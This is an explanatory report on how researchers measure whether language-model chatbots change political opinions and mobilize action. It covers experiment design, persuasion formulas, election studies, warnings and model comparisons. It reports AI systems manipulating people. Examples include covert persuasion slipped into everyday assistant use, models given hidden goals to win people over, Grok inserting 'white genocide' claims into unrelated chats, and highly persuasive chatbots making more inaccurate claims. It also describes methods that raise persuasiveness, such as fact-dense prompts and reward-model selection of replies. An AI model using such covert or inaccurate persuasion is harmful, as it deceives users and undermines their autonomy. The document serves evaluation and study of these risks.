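# Assessing Whether Language Models Can Mobilize Public Opinion

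## What it means for a language model to move public opinion

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots on these models. Because one model can hold a very large number of conversations at once, governments, developers and academic researchers have begun to test whether it could change what many people think or get them to act together. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations (organised attempts to shape public debate while hiding who is behind them) now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

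The results of such tests can look contradictory when they measure different steps of one process. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a single chat with a bot that openly argued against people's views on a universal basic income shifted support for the policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks with an everyday assistant that slipped in such arguments where they fitted shifted it by about 1 point. The first figure measures the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who are certain to have one. The second also depends on how often the subject comes up in ordinary use and how much a chatbot can say about it in passing.

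### From message to action

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992: a person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this division to chatbots and pointed out that earlier studies had mostly measured the second step alone. An assessment of public opinion also has to ask whether the change lasts, whether people act on it, and whether they act jointly. As far as opinions go, the steps multiply:

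**people affected = population × share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts**

The population is everyone the persuader hopes to influence, such as a country's voters. The share reached, or reach, is the fraction of them who receive the message, which is usually far smaller than the fraction who own an account or see an advertisement. The effect is the difference the message makes to the people who receive it. The last factor is how much of that difference remains on the day that matters, such as election day. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) resurveyed participants a month after they talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

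Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, a reach of 0.88 percent. In their survey experiment, a conversation about college tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support for the chatbot's position by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later, so roughly 38 percent of the effect lasted. As a worked example, for an audience of 130 million American adults, these numbers give 130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38, or about 57,000 people. A paid survey fixes reach at 100 percent, which would make the result more than a hundred times larger.

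The formula gives a net figure, the people who moved towards the message minus those who moved away. It yields a number of people only if the effect is measured as a change in the share who hold a view, because an average shift on an opinion scale does not show how many people changed sides. The factors also depend on one another. Velez and colleagues estimated that, even among participants who received them, the covert arguments had less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Multiplying the effect of a full conversation by the reach of a passing remark would therefore give a total that is much too high.

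Changing a stated opinion is an attitude effect, while mobilization means getting people to do something, such as sign a petition, donate, vote or turn up to an event. Mobilization does not simply follow from a change of opinion. Many people already agree with a cause but do nothing for it, and a message can get them to act without changing their opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on chatbots that asked people to sign real petitions. The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and changed behaviour mainly among those who already did. An evaluator who cares about action should therefore use the measured effect on action in the formula. The formula's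 last factor can then largely be ignored for a one-off act such as signing, because a signature does not fade over time.

In collective action, such as a strike or a banned demonstration, the value or safety of taking part depends on how many others join. Multiplying a chatbot's average effect on one person by the number of people it reaches therefore does not give its total effect. Suppose that each of 1,000 workers will strike only if at least 300 others do. If a chatbot persuades 250 of them to strike regardless, 250 people strike. If it persuades 350, the remaining 650 join them and everybody strikes. A modest difference in persuasive effect can thus make little difference to turnout or a very large one, and researchers cannot determine which from experiments on one person at a time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google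 DeepMind study, acknowledges that its tests of one-to-one conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups.

### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence on persuasive effects comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who receives the persuasion. In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 people, a coin toss sends about half of them to a chatbot that argues for a new tax and the rest, the control group, to one that chats about the weather. At the start, 45 percent of each group support the tax. Afterwards, support is 58 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the control group, where it may have risen because the tax was in the news that week. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the groups, 8 points. Comparing the first group's support before and after the conversation would have given 13. Random assignment matters because it means the two groups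 differ only by chance in everything except the conversation.

The meaning of a persuasion result depends on what the control group did. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had none. In the DeepMind study, the control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments, so its figures measure a chatbot's effect beyond that of static text.

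A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. A rise from 50 to 58 percent is 8 percentage points, but a 16 percent increase. Researchers use the same term for shifts on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). An average shift of 8 points on such a scale could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in ten moved by 80.

Researchers can compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. The same shift therefore looks larger on this measure when people's answers are closer together to begin with.

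Every experiment includes only a sample of people, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different answer. The 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With 1,000 people in each group, the 8-point effect of the imaginary tax chatbot has an interval from about 4 to 12 points. With 100 in each group, the interval would run from about −6 to 22. That range includes zero, so researchers could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. The 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues attribute to covert persuasion has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close election.

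A result with a narrow interval may not hold for other people, topics or models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference in this experiment) from external validity (whether it would do so elsewhere). External validity is a practical worry here because Akbulut and colleagues ran the same kind of test in Britain, the United States and India, and found different results in India than in the other two countries on most measures.

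Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the means it would otherwise have used. In a survey experiment from December 2024, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. Relative to a control group, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the video moved it by 0.349. The chatbot had a clear effect, but its uplift over the video was 0.014 points, too little to distinguish from zero. We can infer little about current models from these figures because the model is old, but uplift is calculated the same way for any model.

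The word "uplift" has no settled meaning in the field, so a claim about uplift means little unless its baseline is known. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Security Institute uses it for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, applies it to differences between versions of a model.

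### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whom it reaches

Evaluators measure a model's capability by telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Its tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is how often it tries to sway people without being told to. Reach is a property of the product and covers how many people use it, what they talk about, and whether it can raise a subject by itself.

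How often a model uses manipulative techniques is a poor guide to how much it changes opinion, and the effect can be larger or smaller than the frequency would lead one to expect. Akbulut and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative techniques on some participants, and 30.3 percent of its replies in conversations about public policy contained at least one. With other participants, they gave the model a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side of a policy but didn't mention such techniques, and the rate fell to 8.8 percent. The lower figure is closer to the model's spontaneous tendency to manipulate, but isn't a true measure of it because the model was still told to persuade. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how far they changed opinions or behaviour on public policy.

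Tendency and reach can also change quickly while capability stays the same. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could steer the beliefs of millions of users by altering a chatbot's instructions or training. Testing a model before release would not detect an instruction added later.

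### Argument and manipulation

Much influence is harmless or welcome. Akbulut and colleagues call influence rational persuasion when the persuader's aims are open and the person receives relevant facts and sound reasons. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes influence as manipulation when it occurs without the person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

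Both definitions concern how a message influences someone, which an opinion scale does not record. A participant who moves from 40 to 60 after a good argument produces the same data as one who makes the same move after a false scare. Some evaluators do not try to separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a significant shift of opinion as success in a single category, "persuasion and manipulation".

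The alternative is to examine the text. In the DeepMind study, a second language model searched the replies for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The list does not include plainly false statistics. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. Each line of such a conversation can look like reasoned argument. An assistant could also covertly promote a basic income using only true and relevant points, which would trigger none of the eight signs.

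The signs also don't show which attempts succeed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief, and attacks on an out-group with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt more often when a participant was stubborn.

### Who makes these assessments, and for what decisions

University researchers have run many of the large experiments, often jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* names human influence as one of six risk areas. The institute shares its findings with policymakers in Britain and abroad, and tests advanced models with their developers so that developers can change a model if problems are found. Gausen reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that nearly 100,000 people have taken part in her team's studies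 there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a rise in models' persuasive capabilities and in the use of AI to research political issues.

Developers test their own models to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards. Google DeepMind published some of its manipulation results with the release documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have an interest in how their own models perform on these tests, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to disclose any support from the firms whose systems they evaluate.

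Regulators need assessments to decide which duties apply to which services. European rules mainly address manipulation that causes harm, while China requires a security assessment and a filing from online services it classes as having "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability".

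## Measuring opinion change in a single conversation

Nearly all researchers who measure how far a chatbot can change opinions run some version of the same online experiment. The three studies that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025 were the largest such experiments when they appeared, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 British political issues.

### The standard experiment, step by step

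Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. After a short writing test and a consent form, each participant received one issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained the ratings in their own words. People in the treatment group then talked with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

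The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, and the initial ratings serve only to make the estimate more precise. People's opinions differ from one another far more than a nine-minute conversation will change them, and a statistical model can use the initial ratings to remove much of this existing variation. If the initial and final ratings have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment leaves a fraction 1 − *r*² of the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36 percent, so 360 participants give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without the initial ratings.

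If people who dislike being argued with quit the treatment group partway through, those who remain will look easier to persuade than the public is. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after random assignment, and there was some sign that the rate differed between versions of the experiment. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and reached the same conclusions.

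Some researchers also contact participants again weeks later and repeat the questions without another conversation. Many people take part in such research more than once. The 76,977 participants counted in the British studies were 42,357 different people.

### Choices that change the result

The choice of issue matters because people who already agree with a position have little room to move toward it. For the opening conversations of their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten issues on which the public was fairly evenly divided. They assembled the other 697 issues from polling topics and from positions that GPT-4o generated, and left out topics that referred directly to individual people. Their results are therefore about policies such as housing or taxation, and may not hold for opinions about a well-known politician.

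Starting opinions have a similar influence. The average effect across all the versions the researchers tested was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked American voters how likely they were to vote, and the median answer before the conversation was already 100 percent, the top of the scale. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot ended up 4 points more likely to vote than those who talked with a pro-Harris one. Among those who started at 100, the difference was 0.8 points.

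In some experiments, the chatbot argues against whatever opinion the participant gave at the start. Simply comparing answers before and after the conversation is then misleading, because extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle even without a conversation. A person who answers 90 today may answer 85 tomorrow for no particular reason. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used this design and warned that the change they recorded did not reflect persuasion alone.

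The scale matters too. A referee for the paper by Lin's team, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), asked how many people had crossed the midpoint, because a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Asking people whom they would vote for avoids this problem, but it misses those who have begun to doubt their choice and not yet switched.

Paying participants guarantees the model an audience. Participants in the British studies received a fixed fee and could stop after the second turn. Most kept talking, which suggests that they were interested, but the fee had brought them to the conversation. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert assistant argued its side at least once with only 44 percent of the people assigned to it.

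The choice of control group can change the headline figure severalfold. In the first British study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points compared with no persuasion, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by a further 2.9. The conversation's effect is therefore about 9 points compared with no persuasion, but about 3 compared with the written message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Because both groups spent time with a chatbot, any goodwill or boredom that chatting creates should affect them equally.

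### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, so they could estimate how much each contributed to opinion change.

| Change | Average gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
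| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The estimate for model size comes from a line fitted to the results of 17 models, the largest of which was trained with tens of thousands of times as much computation as the smallest. The effect of size is hard to isolate because companies also train their models in different ways after the initial phase. The researchers therefore took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same additional training in conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among the commercial models the increase was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from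 −1.2 to 1.9, so there was no reliable relationship. The newest models in the experiments date from spring 2025, and the fitted line is a weak basis for predicting how persuasive much larger models are.

Post-training is everything a developer does after that initial phase to shape a model's behaviour. The clearest evidence of its importance comes from two versions of GPT-4o, which researchers believe to be the same size. OpenAI changed the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025, and the later version was considerably more persuasive. The difference was larger than the 3.2-point gain that the fitted line predicts for a model with a hundred times more computation. OpenAI does not disclose what it changed, so the comparison does not show which part of post-training made the difference.

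The researchers also tried two methods of making models more persuasive. They trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first study, but this had no significant effect on persuasion. The other method left the persuading model unchanged and added a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model rated highest.

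The judge helped weak persuaders most. In the July 2025 preprint of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The abstract gives 51 percent as the largest gain from post-training, which is consistent with this increase.

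The researchers concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That is plausible, but their own small model relied on a judge, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's paid service. The training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. An influence operation would need similar data or a judge that someone else had already trained. An operation that relied on OpenAI's service would also be easier for the company to notice than one that ran entirely on a laptop.

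Instructions produced a comparable gain with fewer resources. The researchers wrote eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. The most successful prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more. Moral reframing, which connects a position to values the person already holds, did worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before offering arguments. Human canvassers have had success with both techniques, and the researchers caution that the techniques may fail here because people find an AI less empathetic.

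Personalisation had a smaller effect than its reputation suggests, with no method adding more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and explanation, and in the later studies added details such as age, education and party. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The models in these experiments had only a short profile of each participant, so neither result settles how persuasive a personal assistant could be after months of private conversations.

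Unlike the British team, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over generic ones in their two American studies. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because a much smaller experiment could easily miss conversation's advantage of about 3 points over a written message in the British study.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best chatbot, prompt and training, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would work best. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, where each prediction came from data that excluded that conversation. The average effect in these 500 was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

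### Why facts persuade, and how accurate they are

The best predictor of a chatbot's persuasiveness was its information density, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o to find 466,769 such claims in the chatbots' messages. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

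Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Across all the versions in the experiments, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75 percent among the commercial models. This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Prompts were assigned to chatbots at random, but a prompt that asks for facts probably also makes replies longer and more confident, and either change could make them more persuasive.

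Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test by telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, a chatbot that supported the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre increased the share of participants who would vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. For the Liberal leader Mark Carney, and for both candidates in Poland, the restriction made no significant difference to voting choice. Chatbots can therefore persuade people without using facts, although facts seem to help.

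A second AI model with access to web search rated the accuracy of every claim in the British studies from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. It gave 81 percent of claims a score above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. That is a lenient standard, and the average conceals how far accuracy tended to fall as chatbots became more persuasive:

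- When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.
- That version's claims were accurate less often than those of the August 2024 version, by about 12.5 percentage points.
- Adding the judge to open models reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.
- In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, the chatbots made 22.5 claims on average and 30 percent were inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16 percent.

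False claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one version of Llama to invent information, and it persuaded people no better than a version told to use real facts. This second test is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which could hardly have had a visible effect on opinions.

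Checking individual claims also fails to catch misleading omissions, which are common. David Rand, a senior author on both the British and the election studies, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

### Experiments during three elections

Opinions about candidates are harder to shift than opinions about a policy that people have seldom considered. Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' views of candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the paper, 2,306 Americans took part, and participants in all the experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, as the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*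 describes.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one candidate or one that supported the opponent, then compared the two groups. There was no neutral control group. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote | 95 percent interval |
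|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Because the two chatbots move opinion in opposite directions, these differences are larger than the effect of either one alone. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives a rough estimate of each chatbot's effect. In the United States, the share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share who would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot added 5 points, compared with the 8.4-point difference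 in the table.

The effects were much smaller in the United States than in the other two countries, likely in part because Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people often assume opinions of Trump in particular are nearly fixed. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so fame may not be the only cause.

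The researchers compared their American results, a shift of about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, with those of campaign advertising. One referee described the effects as larger than those of traditional video advertisements, and another as sometimes comparable and sometimes larger. The comparison is between separate studies with different participants, elections and control groups. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot and a video in one experiment and found them about equally persuasive.

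In all three countries, Nature Asia reports, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. In the American experiment, an AI model made by Perplexity rated accuracy, and examples in the supplement by Lin and colleagues show that its scores reflected bias as well as factual errors. It gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, in each case partly because the passage was biased. A referee had raised this problem, asking whether the claim that Trump managed the pandemic effectively is a checkable fact or an opinion. The difference between the candidates may be real, but its size depends on how the rater treats one-sided praise.

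### How long the change lasts

Both teams found that more than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later, but the British evidence is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent remained by comparing people who had talked with GPT-4o to the control group, the same comparison they made on the day of the conversation. An initial effect of about 9 points had therefore shrunk to a little over 3. The follow-up did not include the later, more persuasive chatbots, so these studies cannot establish whether a larger initial effect fades at the same rate.

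For the American election, Lin and colleagues instead measured how well each person's change in opinion immediately after the conversation predicted the change that remained more than a month later. A value of 1 would mean that none of the change had faded, and 0 that all of it had. For candidate preference, the value was 0.34 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44). About 16 percent of participants did not return. If all of them had gone back to their original opinion, the value would fall to 0.25.

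When the researchers compared the two groups' candidate preferences at the follow-up, the difference was 26 percent of the original and was not statistically significant. They argue that this comparison was too imprecise to detect an effect that had shrunk. In their simulations of such experiments, it detected a lasting effect 41 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the calculation based on individual changes.

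The drawback of the more sensitive calculation is that it no longer relies on random assignment. A conversation about Harris and Trump might prompt some people to reconsider their views in a direction that neither chatbot intended. If those people kept their new opinions, the value would be above zero even if all of the persuasion had worn off. The researchers reply that only about eight minutes separated the first two measurements, leaving little time for outside influences. That answers the objection about events in the news, but the conversation itself could still have changed views in unintended ways. The direct comparison offers some support for a lasting effect. The share of people who would vote for Harris was still 3 points higher in the group that had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, though there was no difference in the share for Trump.

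### Warnings and distrust

Warning people about how a chatbot might mislead them can make it much less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom first read a short warning that language models can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, participants discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5, and a further group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

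In the two experiments combined, warnings reduced opinion change by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 59 percent). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no significant effect beyond that of the general warning. People's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning made them more careful about the conversation without making them distrust AI in general.

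The warning could have reduced persuasion by more than half. The chatbots in these experiments mostly argued against the participant's initial opinion, so part of the change among people who saw no warning was probably the natural drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which a warning cannot prevent. Suppose opinions moved 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, and 2 points in each case were drift. The warning would then have cut actual persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two thirds.

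Orchinik and Rand based the warning partly on earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. Those findings are correlational, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions. The warning experiments are better evidence that suspicion itself reduces persuasion, because the warnings that raised suspicion were randomly assigned.

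It is less clear what the warning adds for people who already know the chatbot is meant to persuade them. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their minds. The useful part may be the reminder that a model can be inaccurate or leave things out, since these chatbots rely on factual claims. Orchinik and Rand did not test the parts of the warning separately. They also did not follow participants over time, and the protection may wear off after people see the same notice many times.

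### Changed minds or polite answers

Participants who rate the same statement twice within 15 minutes, with a one-sided chatbot conversation in between, can easily guess what the researchers are studying. Some may then change their answer to be helpful. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and it is the most serious doubt about experiments of this type because researchers cannot tell from an opinion scale whether an answer is sincere or polite.

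Politeness cannot easily explain why some chatbots were more persuasive than others. In the British studies, every persuasive chatbot tried to win the participant over, so participants had much the same hint about what the researchers expected whether the chatbot used facts or moral appeals. If they were only being polite, their opinions should have shifted by similar amounts. The differences between versions are therefore more trustworthy than the overall level of persuasion, which politeness could have raised by the same few points for every version.

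Comparing two opposing chatbots does not remove the bias from participants who shift their answers out of politeness. Such participants would move towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot and towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one, which would widen the gap between the groups from both sides. Using a neutral conversation as the control would at least limit this bias to one group.

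The results after a month are better evidence of a real change, because the chatbot is gone by then and a participant who wanted to please would have to remember which side it had taken. If everything that faded in the British follow-up was politeness, about 3 of the original 9 points would be genuine. The genuine change could be smaller than that, since some people may have remembered their earlier answer and wanted to appear consistent. It could also have been much larger on the day, because people forget arguments.

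The effect of warnings fits either explanation. People who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might examine its claims more critically. They might also be persuaded just as much as everyone else but be unwilling to admit it to the researcher who warned them. Donations help somewhat, because they make an insincere answer costly. One of the five questions in the housing experiment by Orchinik and Rand asked participants to direct $100 to one of two organisations with different views on development. However, the main result averages that decision with four opinion ratings, so it does not show whether the warning changed where people sent the money.

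Researchers could distinguish real opinion change from politeness by asking for the later opinion in a survey that appears to come from someone else and does not mention the chatbot. Participants would then have no reason to connect the questions with the conversation, and so no reason to answer out of politeness. If the people who had talked with the persuasive chatbot still differed from the control group, politeness could not explain the difference.

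## Comparing models with one another and with skilled human persuaders

To measure how much more effective a chatbot is than existing advertisements, volunteers and professional campaigners, researchers need another baseline in addition to the neutral control group. The right baseline depends on the decision they face.

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Another model | Does one company's model, or a new release, carry more risk than the rest? |
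| A campaign advertisement | Would a campaign gain by replacing what it does now? |
| An untrained person | Could a chatbot do the work of volunteers or paid commenters? |
| An expert | Is the model more persuasive than the people a wealthy client could already hire? |

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, leading models moved opinions about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points but champion debaters by only 4.6. Some developers' safety policies set their thresholds by comparison with human experts, so the lead over ordinary people matters little under those policies.

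### Seven models and a campaign advertisement

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, which began in August 2025, chatbots argued either that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, or that the US federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. The researchers counted how many people supported the chatbot's position afterwards.

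On immigration, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. A 43-second campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5 points, 6.8 points less than the chatbots did. These figures don't adjust for the time people spent on each, and a conversation could last just over eight minutes.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead borrowed an estimate of the advertisement's effect, 9.7 points, from their 2025 study. They then gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones in age, politics and other respects, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. This adjustment roughly doubles the chatbots' lead, from about 4 points to about 8, so the size of the lead depends heavily on it. The immigration result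 is more trustworthy because all the participants took part in the same experiment.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement. Four models each argued against the participant's initial position, which gave every model four results. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | For lower fees | Against lower fees | For $15 wage | Against $15 wage | Combined |
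|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

The researchers had planned to combine the four results using a method that assumes a single true effect and gives more weight to more precise results. They switched to a random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ between issues and positions, estimates how much it differs, and adds that variation to the uncertainty. When results differ as widely as these, this method also weights them almost equally. They report that the findings hold with both methods.

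The combined figures have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, from 8.7 to 28.6 points for Claude and from 5.9 to 17.8 for Grok. The overlap is not a good reason to think the models may be equally persuasive, because much of the width comes from differences between the issues, which were the same for every model. Comparisons within a column are therefore more informative. Claude beat Grok in all four columns, and for lower college fees their intervals do not overlap.

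Grok's last place is the most stable part of the ranking. Grok also came last in every column when the researchers used the full five-point agreement scale instead of counting supporters. Claude's first place is less secure. GPT-5 did better at arguing against lower fees, and the two models practically tied in the combined results on the five-point scale, with 0.58 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-5. In the August experiment, an earlier Claude model led on both issues, while Grok 4 came last on immigration but slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

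The ranking of the models depends more on their instructions than on the issue. Half the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The other half received an instruction to use facts and evidence, which had been the most effective instruction in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points and Claude 17.4. With the instruction to use facts, Claude's effect rose to 20.3 points and GPT-5's fell to 11.0, the lowest of the four models. GPT-4.1's effect had also fallen with this instruction in August.

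To learn what a determined user could achieve, an evaluator should compare the models using the instructions that make each one most persuasive. On that basis, Claude and GPT-5 are equally persuasive. Refusals had almost no effect on the ranking. In the November experiment, the models argued as instructed in all but one conversation, in which Claude discussed both sides.

To look for reasons, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. GPT-5 with the plain instruction stood out for urging people to act, for example by calling a state representative, and conversations with more of this urging showed larger changes of opinion. The urging may not have caused those changes, because chatbots may suggest a phone call once someone has started to agree. Citing named sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change.

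### Ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers

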